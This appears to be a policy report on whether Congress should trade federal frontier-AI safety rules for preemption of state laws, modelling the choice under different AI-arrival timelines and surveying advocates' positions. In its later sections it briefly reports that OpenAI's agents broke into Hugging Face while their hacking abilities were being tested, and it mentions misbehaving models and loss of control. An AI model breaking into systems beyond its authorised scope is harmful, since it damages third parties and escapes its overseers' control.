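A federal floor would remove most of the reason for safety advocates to disagree about the bargain. The federal duties would apply everywhere, and California could still pass a stricter law in 2028 if it saw a new danger. The Washington Examiner quoted Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project as complaining that GAAIA "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A federal floor would address that complaint for frontier safety. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and someone who expects AGI in 2050 could both support it, because neither would have to guess how long federal law should preempt state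 laws.

Industry wants preemption because it would make the rules uniform, but a floor provides little uniformity. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presented the July bill as a single national framework that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Broadband Breakfast reported a Computer & Communications Industry Association estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions and concerns AI laws in general. A floor would deliver only a small part of any savings.

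A federal floor displaces only the state laws that burden companies least. Removing California's 15-day reporting deadline would hardly help a developer that already had to meet a federal deadline of 72 hours. If New York then required reports within 24 hours, that rule would stand, and the developer would have to reorganise its staff to meet it.

A federal floor might still reduce the number of state laws in practice. State legislators who acted because Congress had not would have less reason to keep passing laws once a strong federal law existed. Companies can't rely on that, though, and a single demanding law in a large state might change how they build models for the whole country.

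Broadband Breakfast noted that it is also still unclear which state laws would count as "more protective". California's SB 53 gives developers longer to report most incidents than the July FRONTIER Act bill would, but it protects whistleblowers, which the bill does not. A judge who compared the two as a whole might uphold SB 53 or displace it. Comparing them provision by provision would keep the whistleblower protection and remove the slower deadline, which seems closer to the purpose of a federal floor.

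If a federal official made the decision, the floor's security would depend on that official's view of state regulation. California's power to set stricter car pollution rules similarly depends on federal waivers. More than a dozen other states adopted its standards, but by November 2025 California had lost the waiver behind its recent rules for cars and trucks, according to Alvarez. A floor that courts applied directly would take longer to produce clear answers but would be harder for one administration to undo.

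Developers also have less time to bargain than they might like. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, said in May 2026 that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep adopting different laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). That might make some companies accept a floor with a few extra concessions, or it might equally make them fight harder for a ceiling now.

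### The same trade at three arrival dates

The following example, invented for this report, shows how the decision to accept a three-year ceiling depends on when a dangerous capability arrives.

Let G be the value of having federal rules in force when the capability arrives, beyond what existing state rules provide. Let L be the value of having a stronger state law in force at that time. If Congress accepts the trade today, the federal rules take effect after one year, and states cannot pass stronger laws for three years.

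If Congress refuses the trade, a comparable federal law and a stronger state law may both still pass later. Suppose the federal law passes at a rate of 0.15 a year, or about a 14 percent chance in any given year, and the state law at a rate of 0.5, or about 39 percent. Suppose also that each law takes effect a year after it passes. A law that passes at rate r is then in force by year T with probability 1 − e^(−r(T − 1)).

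**Arrival within a year.** Neither choice matters, because no new law of either kind would be in force.

**Arrival in year 3.** If Congress refused, a federal law would be in force with probability 1 − e^(−0.3), or 0.259. Accepting makes it certain, so the gain is 0.741 G. A stronger state law would have been in force with probability 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632, and accepting rules it out, so the loss is 0.632 L. Accepting is better if L is less than 0.741/0.632, or about 1.17, times G. Someone who expects arrival in year 3 should accept even if a stronger state law would be slightly more valuable than the federal one, because the state law might not have passed in time.

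**Arrival in year 8.** The answer now depends on what happened when the first three years ran out.

| After year 3 | Gain from accepting | Cost of accepting | Accept if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress renews everything | 0.350 G | 0.970 L | L is below about 0.36 G |
| Everything lapses | None | 0.105 L | Never |
| Only the block on states lapses | 0.350 G | 0.105 L | L is below about 3.3 G |
| Only the federal duties lapse | None | 0.970 L | Never |

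Over seven years without the block, a stronger state law would almost certainly have taken effect, and Congress would probably have passed its own law too. Renewing everything therefore gives up much more state protection for a smaller federal gain. The FRONTIER Act's permanent block works like a full renewal for any state law it covers.

If the whole law lapses, G is lost. States can start again in year 3 and have a stronger law in force by year 8 with probability 0.865, compared with 0.970 if they had never stopped, so the remaining loss from accepting is 0.105 L. This estimate favors accepting because it assumes that the temporary law did not delay a lasting one. If Congress had to begin again in year 3 at the same rate of 0.15, the chance of a federal law by year 8 would be 45 percent instead of 65 percent, and accepting would lose another 0.20 G.

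The length of the block matters only if the capability arrives after a shorter block would have ended. This table shows the losses from blocks that expire on time.

| Length of block | Cost if arrival is in year 3 | Cost if arrival is in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 0.632 L | 0.105 L |
| Five years | 0.632 L | 0.338 L |
| Ten years | 0.632 L | 0.970 L |

Bargaining a ten-year block on state laws down to three years would gain nothing for someone who is sure that advanced AI will arrive in year 3. That person should bargain instead over the federal duties or the kinds of state law covered. The length should matter a great deal to someone who expects arrival in year 8. The 2025 moratorium offered no federal rules, so G was zero and the moratorium fails this test at either date.

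Few people are sure of an arrival date. If Congress renews everything, someone who gives equal odds to arrival within a year, in year 3 and in year 8 should accept the trade when L is below about 0.68 G. If everything lapses, the threshold rises to about 1.0 G, because the lapse removes most of the loss in the year-8 case and the main benefit comes in year 3 anyway.

A floor eliminates the L term, so accepting one is better than no deal whenever G is positive, but getting one passed is difficult. Suppose L is half of G and the capability arrives in year 3. A ceiling that Congress would pass today is worth 0.741 G − 0.316 G, or 0.425 G. Rejecting it to hold out for an immediate floor makes sense only if the floor has at least a 57 percent chance of passing. If the capability instead arrives in year 8 and the block is renewed, the ceiling is worse than no deal, so holding out loses nothing.

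The results are sensitive to how likely Congress is to act later. If the federal rate were 0.3 a year instead of 0.15, accepting today would gain less, because Congress would be more likely to pass a comparable law anyway. The threshold for year 3 would fall from 1.17 G to 0.87 G, and the threshold for year 8 with renewal would fall from 0.36 G to 0.13 G. A reader who expects the new Congress to be much more willing to pass a frontier law should therefore be much more reluctant to accept a ceiling.

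The model omits several things that could change the answer. It treats federal and state laws as passing independently, although state laws may push Congress to act and blocking them would remove that pressure. It also adds G and L, which overstates what would be lost by accepting the trade, because a state law that did much the same job as the federal one would be worth less once both existed. Finally, it leaves out the chance that a stronger state law would be badly written, or that the White House or a court would stop it.

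It also counts only whether rules are in force on the day the capability arrives. Federal officials who had spent two years reading incident reports might handle that day much better than officials who had just started, and some of their knowledge would survive a lapse in the law. But a capability that arrives in year 3 may keep causing harm in year 4, when a state that had just regained its powers could still respond.

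## Which timing assumptions each group stated

Anyone who used the example above to choose a side would have to say when they expect a dangerous capability to arrive. Most organisations that took positions on preemption in 2026 gave no such date. They said that AI is advancing quickly or that Congress acts slowly, and both statements fit almost any timeline.

### Three kinds of claim about time

A dated forecast gives a year, or a number of years, for some level of AI. In 2025, for example, Amodei said that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. A reader can compare that forecast with a three-year block on state laws to see whether the block would still be in force at that point.

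A general claim that AI moves fast doesn't help anyone choose between a three-year and a ten-year block on state laws. It is a reason to doubt any fixed rule, state or federal, and people can sincerely make it whether they expect AGI in 2027 or 2050.

Claims about the political calendar concern when legislators will be able or willing to act. For example, Leicht warns that a brief opening in early 2027 will close before the presidential primaries, a claim that doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

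In the table below, "none found" means that no public statement turned up. The group may still have a view.

| Group | On GAAIA | On the FRONTIER Act | Timeline stated | Does the timeline do work in the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (Brad Carson) | Opposed: a "generational mistake" | Better, but "key concerns remain" | None found | No date, but the speed of AI does some |
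| Alliance for Secure AI (Brendan Steinhauser) | Liked the audits, opposed the preemption | None found | None found | No date, but it signed a letter that appeals to speed |
| Encode (Nathan Calvin) | None found on the draft itself; joined a petition against preemption | "very much a step in the right direction" | None found | No |
| AVERI (Nat Purser) | "some concerns" | "strongest ai safety proposal to date" | None found | No |
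| Zvi Mowshowitz | None found | None found | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Not in his case against an earlier preemption plan |
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | None found by name | None found | Powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold "a year or two longer" | Yes |
| OpenAI (Chris Lehane) | "a productive step forward" | None found | An AI researcher by March 2028, a target it stated elsewhere | No |

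Three of the seven have put a date on some AI milestone, and only Anthropic uses its date to argue about preemption.

### Advocates who appeal to speed

Carson is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who now runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. He said that GAAIA would stop states from "addressing emerging AI harms in an era of fast-moving technology", according to MacKenzie in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. He contrasted two decades of state action on technology companies with two decades of stalling in Congress. His argument holds if AI changes faster than Congress legislates, which would be true on every timeline in the forecasts above. The laws he wanted to protect covered artists, civil rights and children online as well as catastrophic risk.

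State lawmakers made a similar argument. In their June letter against GAAIA, hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they objected to restricting legislators "at a moment of rapid technological transformation".

A second letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, comes closer to stating a timeline. In it, more than a hundred organisations asked congressional leaders to reject the draft and warned against restraining states "through the most consequential years this technology will ever have". Read literally, this means that the next three years matter more than any later ones, which someone who expects AGI in 2050 would have trouble accepting. But the letter doesn't specify an event or a probability. Its signatories include the Alliance for Secure AI, the Writers Guild of America West and Baltimore Clayworks, a pottery centre, so they are unlikely to share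 a forecast.

The same letter says that Congress can pass the draft's worthwhile parts on their own merits "whenever it likes". This contradicts Leicht, who thinks the chances to pass a frontier law will be few and brief. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim about the most consequential years. If the next three years matter that much, a federal safety law passed in the fourth would come too late to serve most of its purpose, and the coalition would need some reason to think Congress will act sooner without a trade.

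Steinhauser's own objection is about protections rather than timing. He told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. He praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. His organisation, the Alliance, has used the speed of AI to argue for both federal and state action. One of its employees had appealed to urgency when calling for a federal framework, and the Alliance has signed a letter that cites the speed of AI in support of state action.

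Encode, an AI policy group, opposed the 2025 moratorium by pointing to existing harms. In a statement that year, it applauded a letter from 260 state lawmakers about children's safety online, scams against older people and risks to patients. Its general counsel, Calvin, welcomed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. He said that important issues remained, without naming them, and gave no view on how soon AI might become dangerous.

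Mowshowitz has one of the shortest published timelines of anyone discussed here. In March 2026 the White House proposed a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. He rejected it because it would override state frontier laws and replace them with almost nothing, though he could imagine accepting a well-written bill that spared those laws. His objection would hold on any timeline in which frontier AI eventually becomes dangerous, and he made it eight months before publishing his forecast for 2027.

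Two groups made a different timing argument, about when the law itself would start working. Carson pointed out that the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws immediately, while the market of private auditors it relies on "will take years to set up", as Americans for Responsible Innovation reported. AVERI asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. These objections matter most to someone with a short timeline, though neither group said so. They also hold if AI develops slowly, since nobody gains from a period in which no law applies.

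### Anthropic's conditions and OpenAI's preference

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contains the clearest link between a date and a position on preemption. Amodei thinks powerful AI will probably follow if scaling laws (the regular gains from training models with more computing power and data) hold for "only a year or two longer". Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

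Anthropic uses its forecast of fast AI progress to argue both that Congress should act urgently and that states should keep their powers until it does. In a summary that shares its title with Amodei's essay, the company repeated his call for Congress to go beyond transparency rules. It also wrote that dealing with AI risks "cannot wait for action in Washington". The two positions conflict only when a proposed bill would create federal rules in exchange for limiting state powers.

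Anthropic (2026) said Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in Anthropic's policy framework. Even then, Anthropic would limit preemption to the specific functions that Congress takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing or licensing evaluators, and have judges resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. Under its proposal, complying with the federal rules would not shield a company from lawsuits.

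Anthropic said in its summary that the government needed more authority to block dangerous models than any existing proposal in Congress would give it. GAAIA had been public for days and contained no such authority, so it seems to fall short of what Anthropic called for. It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act does too.

| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
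| First outside evaluation | Within six months of enactment | Yearly audits after one year; licensed assessments later |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to block a model | Yes, in one of several forms | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Penalties | Rise with global revenue and repeated violations | Fixed maximum for each violation |

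The bill would block state laws on roughly the functions that Anthropic would let Congress take over. But it is weaker than Anthropic's framework on several points, and stricter only on incident reports. By the company's own test, Congress should strengthen the federal duties before it preempts any state laws. This is an inference from the framework, since Anthropic does not appear to have commented on the bill by name.

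The framework also allows for uncertainty about timing in a way that neither federal proposal does. Developers would publish risk reports every six months, and Anthropic says they may have to do so more often if AI progress accelerates. A regulator could review each year which developers the rules cover. Because disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take years to build, the framework calls for governments to start on them now, which they can do without Congress preempting any state law.

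OpenAI reached a more favourable view of GAAIA without using a forecast. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called many of the draft's provisions "thoughtful and worthy of support". He argued that states lack the expertise and the access to classified information needed to test advanced models, and that differing laws would take money away from safety work. He mentioned that models were becoming more capable, but his argument would be the same if progress took 20 years.

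Because Congress has not acted, Lehane wants states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes an OpenAI blueprint, published two days before GAAIA, that would write the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Lehane wants other states to copy the elements those laws share and warns against "policy creep" beyond them. That leaves little room for the stronger state laws that Bullock expects in 2027 and after.

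OpenAI preferred federal rules before any of these bills existed. In March 2025 it proposed that companies that voluntarily let the government review their models should gain protection from state rules on frontier security. Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the appeal was that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". By July 2026 the company still wanted a national standard but was offering much more in return, with Lehane accepting mandatory audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protections.

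### Which claims are common on each side

Both opponents and supporters most often made general claims about speed. Carson, Fiefia, the state lawmakers and the coalition argued that a three-year block is too long for a technology that changes so quickly. Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft, said in a press release quoted by MeriTalk that AI is "advancing rapidly, which is why Congress must take a thoughtful and bipartisan approach". According to Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, said the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He concluded that Congress should rely on independent verifiers, who can update their methods without a new law.

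The groups use the same premise to argue for leaving states alone, for national legislation and for private auditors. The premise doesn't show which is best, because each group thinks its preferred institution adapts fastest.

Claims about the political calendar come mostly from people who want a federal deal, and Leicht's case depends entirely on them. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now said that in an ideal world federal standards for frontier models would have passed a year earlier. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy thought seven weeks from draft to bill was "astounding" for Congress. Opponents usually say that Congress is always slow, which makes waiting for a better bill look less harmful than it does to Leicht. But if Congress almost never acts, refusing a bill that could pass also does more harm.

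None of the supporters whom Trahan's office quoted in July gave a date for any AI capability. Only two people tied a date to their argument, Amodei in his essay and Bullock in his article on GAAIA, where he gave ten years, possibly two. Both take a middle position in the dispute. They want a strong federal law soon and reject broad preemption, but would accept narrow preemption in exchange for rigorous federal rules.

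That is a very small sample. Organisations may also have tactical reasons not to mention dates. A group that lobbies beside unions and parents' organisations gains little by telling a senator that superintelligence may arrive in 2027, and it could lose credibility if that doesn't happen. Its staff might still think about timelines constantly, so the absence of dates in its public statements doesn't show that dates have no influence on its decisions.

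### Whether timelines explain the split

Anthropic and OpenAI, the closest available comparison, give similar dates but take different positions on state laws, which suggests that timelines don't cause the disagreement. Amodei's "year or two" from June 2026 runs from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Anthropic would leave states full authority until Congress passes a law as strong as its own framework, while OpenAI supports much of GAAIA and wants states to stay close to a common template.

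The two timelines are only roughly comparable, because one company stated a target and the other a forecast, and an AI researcher may arrive well before a "country of geniuses." The companies also agree on more than their statements about preemption suggest, since both want mandatory outside audits and would leave child safety to the states. These rules would bind both companies, so commercial interest could explain their positions just as well as any belief about the future.

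A better test keeps the person the same and changes the bill. GAAIA appeared on 4 June and the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Between the two, several advocates became much more favourable:

- Bullock had judged GAAIA "net-negative" as written. He called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" and said that the next step was to pass this kind of legislation.
- Encode had helped to collect thousands of petition signatures in Massachusetts against preemption. Calvin found the new bill "meaningfully better" than the draft.
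- Purser of AVERI said that her concerns about the draft had given way to confidence that Congress was "evolving their approach quickly".
- Carson moved less. He acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some critical concerns, but he still thought the preemption clause left a serious hole in oversight.

None of them announced a new timeline during those seven weeks. Bullock's case is the most informative because he had said beforehand what would change his mind. In his article on GAAIA, he complained mainly that the preemption was too broad, that whistleblowers had too little protection, and that developers might not have to act on auditors' findings. The July bill narrowed the preemption, but it dropped whistleblower protection and still did not clearly require developers to follow auditors' advice. Even so, he now wanted Congress to pass a bill like it.

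The new bill also added the emergency power to stop dangerous models and a shorter deadline for incident reports. The news changed in those weeks too. Knapp cited recent cases of misbehaving models, including an incident that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and Leicht said the bill was worth pursuing especially "after the past few weeks". Some advocates may privately have become more worried about the near future and therefore more willing to accept a federal law. Trahan's office also chose which statements to publish and was unlikely to choose hostile ones.

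Timelines might still explain what people objected to in the new bill. The FRONTIER Act would block fewer state laws than GAAIA, but permanently rather than for three years. Someone who expects the decisive years to come before 2030 gains a lot from the narrower block and loses little from its permanence, which should matter much more to someone who expects those years in the 2040s. Bullock, who takes a two-year timeline seriously, praised the bill in his published statement without mentioning that the block is permanent. Carson, who gave no timeline, complained that the bill would be "permanently tying the hands of states".

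This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence. Bullock's statement was only a few sentences long, and in it he said the bill had flaws that he did not list. Carson could object to a permanent block whatever his AI timeline, because he doubts Congress would ever remove it.

Two weeks after METR's report on Anthropic, Trahan published her plan to let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues reported that the plan would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, which METR's report had made people worry about. But Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, which gave her a reason to ask for more whatever she thought about METR's findings. The election alone can explain the change to preemption. If the November forecasts influenced her at all, the clearest sign is the added duties for developers.

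### Distrust, allies and the scope of preemption

At least three other explanations could account for much of the split. Advocates may doubt that the federal government would enforce its own rules, want to stand by the groups that helped them defeat preemption before, or object to how many state laws a bill would block.

**Distrust of federal enforcement.** J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without enough federal staff, GAAIA would be "just words on paper". The Examiner also reported that, under the draft, the federal government could freeze a state attorney general's lawsuit by filing its own case. An administration that disliked enforcement could therefore neglect the law and also take cases away from states that wanted to pursue them.

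Distrust is a good explanation for opposing both bills but a poor one for changing sides. The Commerce Department would run the new regime under either bill, and the later one gave it no dedicated budget. Bullock and Steinhauser both felt some distrust, but it did not determine their positions. Bullock doubted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took AI safety seriously but supported the FRONTIER Act anyway. Steinhauser opposed GAAIA's preemption but thought relying on federally licensed auditors was less risky than doing without them.

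The Alliance for Secure AI signed the coalition's letter alongside unions, artists' groups and children's advocates. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode ran their Massachusetts petition with partners such as Public Citizen and Demand Progress. An advocate who values those alliances might reject a good frontier bill that harmed an ally's cause, partly because the ally helped defeat the 2025 moratorium and might be needed again.

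Nobody has said publicly that this is why they opposed a bill, and it would be an odd thing to admit. Steinhauser's complaint about child safety could reflect loyalty or simply concern for children. Encode welcomed the FRONTIER Act while Carson, its petition partner, was still calling for critical changes, which is some evidence against a strong form of loyalty.

**The scope of preemption** is the explanation that best fits the movement between June and July. The sponsors moved most of the way toward Bullock's one-to-one exchange, and several advocates responded roughly as he had said they would. Purser cited the narrower preemption as a reason for her support, though she also cited the strong auditing provisions.

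The clause's scope also gives a reason for the coalition's opposition besides loyalty. The signatories of the letter that Check My Ads published shared Bullock's worry that rules about how an AI must behave could count as rules about "development", since companies may have to retrain a model to comply. They feared that companies would use this argument against laws on self-driving cars and on unauthorised AI copies of performers. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a case before a judge ruled, so the clause could protect companies even if courts would read it narrowly.

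A safety advocate might have supported the July bill because it blocked fewer state laws, or because supporting it no longer meant abandoning an ally. It is hard to tell which, because the bill's exceptions provided both reasons. According to Broadband Breakfast, they preserve general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, and protections for minors. Those are the laws that the safety groups' allies care about most.

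A bill that safety groups liked and their allies still opposed would help distinguish the two explanations. The FRONTIER Act could be such a bill. When GAAIA came out, MeriTalk reported that AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler opposed preemption of state authority over AI's "development and implementation" in general, and a narrower block on state laws would still conflict with that position. If the Alliance for Secure AI backed the July bill over the unions' objections, loyalty would seem a weak explanation for its earlier stance. If it kept opposing the bill, its reasons could still be loyalty, distrust of federal enforcement or the lack of a sunset clause.

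## What happened while no bargain passed, 2025 to 2026

Leicht proposed his deal in autumn 2025. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a binding law for frontier developers nor a general block on state AI laws. The period is therefore a partial test of each side's predictions about delay. Supporters of a deal had warned that delay would leave the country without federal protection while AI improved, and that later terms would be worse. Opponents had expected states to keep legislating and Congress to make better offers.

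### Eleven bills and no vote on the House floor

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove the ten-year moratorium |
| Late 2025 | Supporters fail to put preemption into the annual defence bill |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs his order against state AI laws; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a national standard that would override many state AI laws |
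| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan publish GAAIA |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan publishes her outline of a federal floor |

GAAIA was 269 pages long and covered so many subjects that, as a single bill, it could have gone to eight House committees. It was split into eleven bills instead. Saxena reports that the House Science Committee approved its share in July, but the article is inconsistent about whether that share was all eleven bills or only some of them. The frontier safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to the House record.

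On 17 September Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and said the House could combine the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December. The day before, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and 106 colleagues had asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on household electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

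By the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. A December vote on the combined package therefore looks unlikely. Democrats take over the House in January and would gain little by voting now for a version they are replacing.

On 20 November the Senate voted 62–33 for a bill to speed up approval of projects on federal land, including data centres. Fourteen Democrats and an independent joined most Republicans, and the House opened its own debate on 1 December, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026). The vote is evidence that 60 senators can still agree on a contested bill that affects the AI industry, although this bill does not concern frontier safety.

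### Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

Trahan said she supported a federal bill because of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. She and Obernolte published GAAIA about two months later. The announcement probably influenced her support more than the bill's text, since two months is very little time to write 269 pages on subjects from school curricula to cybersecurity.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to OpenAI's August report on the incident. The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, so the break-in had little time to affect its wording.

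It may have had more effect on what legislators did next. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly investigate malfunctions and compromises of AI systems and tell Congress what went wrong. Democrats said their oversight would cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Trahan's rewrite would expand incident reporting. These steps are consistent with Congress having Hugging Face in mind, though the main evidence for a link is their timing.

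Leicht wrote in autumn 2025 that "neither warning shots nor movement-building will suffice" to produce a frontier safety law, and so far he has been right. Two alarming events in four months were followed by a draft, a bill, a letter and a caucus, but no floor vote on frontier safety. Liccardo complained in September that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm, but Congress did not vote even after a documented break-in. This record is a reason for people with short timelines to be somewhat less confident that the next accident will force a law through.

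### What the delay had cost and gained by December

If Congress had taken Leicht's advice at once and the president had signed a law with the FRONTIER Act's terms on 31 December 2025, developers would have had to publish reports on new models straight away. The Secretary of Commerce could have issued an emergency order when Anthropic announced Mythos. The incident-reporting channel would have been due at the end of June, just before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report the break-in, because the bill counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident. But the first safety frameworks would not have been due until 31 December 2026, and licensed assessments until around mid-2027 at the earliest.

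So the main protections would only be starting now. If the president signs the same law in mid-2027 instead, the frameworks will be due in mid-2028, 18 months later than in the imagined case. The country went without an emergency power and an incident channel during 2026 because of the delay, but the delay matters most in 2027 and early 2028, when a superhuman AI researcher is likely according to the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

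This comparison overstates what supporters could have had. Nobody was offering the FRONTIER Act in 2025. Ball had proposed disclosure duties, and Leicht also wanted some light testing or company regulation. Leicht wrote in *The Flood*, a July essay, that even the June 2026 draft was "in all likelihood" never going to pass. If so, the safety groups that opposed it gave up very little.

Leicht complains that those groups may have scared off future allies. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that did not mention the draft's safety rules. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He argues that a politician who wanted to trade other priorities for frontier safety might now expect the same treatment. That would be a real disadvantage of waiting, but it is hard to measure, and Trahan moved toward her critics' position afterwards.

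Waiting also left New York free to enact the RAISE Act and Illinois free to require outside audits. A deal like the one Leicht wanted would probably have blocked both. But of the three state frontier laws, only California's SB 53 applied during 2026, and Newsom had signed it before Leicht made his proposal. So the benefits of waiting, like most of the drawbacks, come in 2027 or later.

Federal offers improved in the meantime. From the 2025 moratorium to Trahan's outline, each required less of the states than the one before, except that the FRONTIER Act dropped GAAIA's three-year limit. The safety groups had bet on roughly this. As Leicht describes their reasoning, new state laws and growing public attention would keep improving the deal, so they should defeat weak offers early. Nobody knows yet whether Congress will pass a better offer.

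Two states moved the other way. Colorado's replacement for its AI Act relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC said that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. That change matters little for catastrophic risk, but the loss of Utah's HB 286 matters more, as it left the state without a frontier law. The bill would also have required child protection plans for chatbots with a million monthly users if children could foreseeably reach them. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill, while Broadband Breakfast says that it died in the state Senate after the White House's letter.

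The administration also kept trying to limit state laws without Congress, for example through the Federal Trade Commission's July proposal. Advocates who refuse a bargain preserve the states' legal freedom to act, but they can't assume that states under this pressure will use it.

### The midterms and the president's veto

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, but with 56 senators they need four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

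The new majority can do a good deal without passing a frontier law. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says it can "investigate, fund, delay, and decline". For instance, Congress could pay for technical staff at CAISI or deny the Justice Department money for lawsuits against state AI laws. Either would help safety advocates without requiring them to accept preemption in exchange. Government funding runs out on 11 December, so some of these choices may fall to the outgoing Congress. That Congress could also attach preemption to a must-pass bill, as supporters of preemption tried to do in 2025.

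Jones Walker thinks the election made broad preemption much less likely. A national standard with support from both parties may now need federal minimum protections, state enforcement, or exceptions for areas such as employment and privacy. Earlier remarks suggested what each side might accept. Republican House leader Steve Scalise had said that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had pointed out that many Democrats recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal floor for privacy. Brad Carson had said that with a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". All three remarks appear in an article on the website of Lieu's office.

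Leicht expected in early 2026 that Trump would probably sign whatever AI law emerged from the new Congress, because vetoing a bill both parties supported would hurt Vice President JD Vance if he ran in 2028. That reasoning is plausible for a bipartisan bill, but it applies less well to Trahan's rewrite, which so far has no public support from her Republican co-author. The threat of a veto could also make it harder to find four Republican senators to support a bill, long before it reached the president.

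A narrower law might have a better chance of passing. Jones Walker singles out the Stop Rogue AI Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced. It would have federal standards-writers set out how organisations should track AI agents, check their identity and control them. Its subject is close to what went wrong at Hugging Face, and its terms are familiar from cybersecurity. But standards for agents would fall far short of audits of frontier developers, and members would have to reintroduce this bill too if it does not pass by January.

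### How Leicht's predictions have held up

Leicht's case for an early deal depended on three predictions: that the opening for a frontier law would shrink after the midterms, that safety advocates would lose influence, and that super-PAC money would isolate them.

It is too early to judge whether the opening has shrunk, because the new Congress has not met. Interest in AI has not shrunk. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Agreement between the parties is less certain, because Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own committees' powers. At the December panel, Schruers was less doubtful than Fiefia and Butler and expected some federal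 movement, but he too questioned how comprehensive any law would be. Leicht had already softened his prediction by forecasting a brief opening in early 2027, and in the same essay he correctly expected deadlock until the midterms.

Leicht's prediction that safety advocates would lose influence has mostly failed so far. Voters elected two architects of state AI laws to Congress, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. The FRONTIER Act moved toward what safety advocates had asked for, and the new caucus already has more than two dozen members. In his July essay, Leicht himself wondered how many co-sponsors the safety groups had frightened away from GAAIA, which implies that they still had influence.

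He was more accurate in expecting other worries about AI to crowd out frontier safety, though data centres had more influence in 2026 than jobs or children. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used that opposition to unseat Republicans. Many of the new members have a mandate to be tough on AI companies, but they may not spend their time on audits and incident reports.

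Leicht thought that safety donors could never match the industry's financial reach. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the final figures for Leading the Future and Public First, a network that Carson co-leads and Anthropic partly funds.

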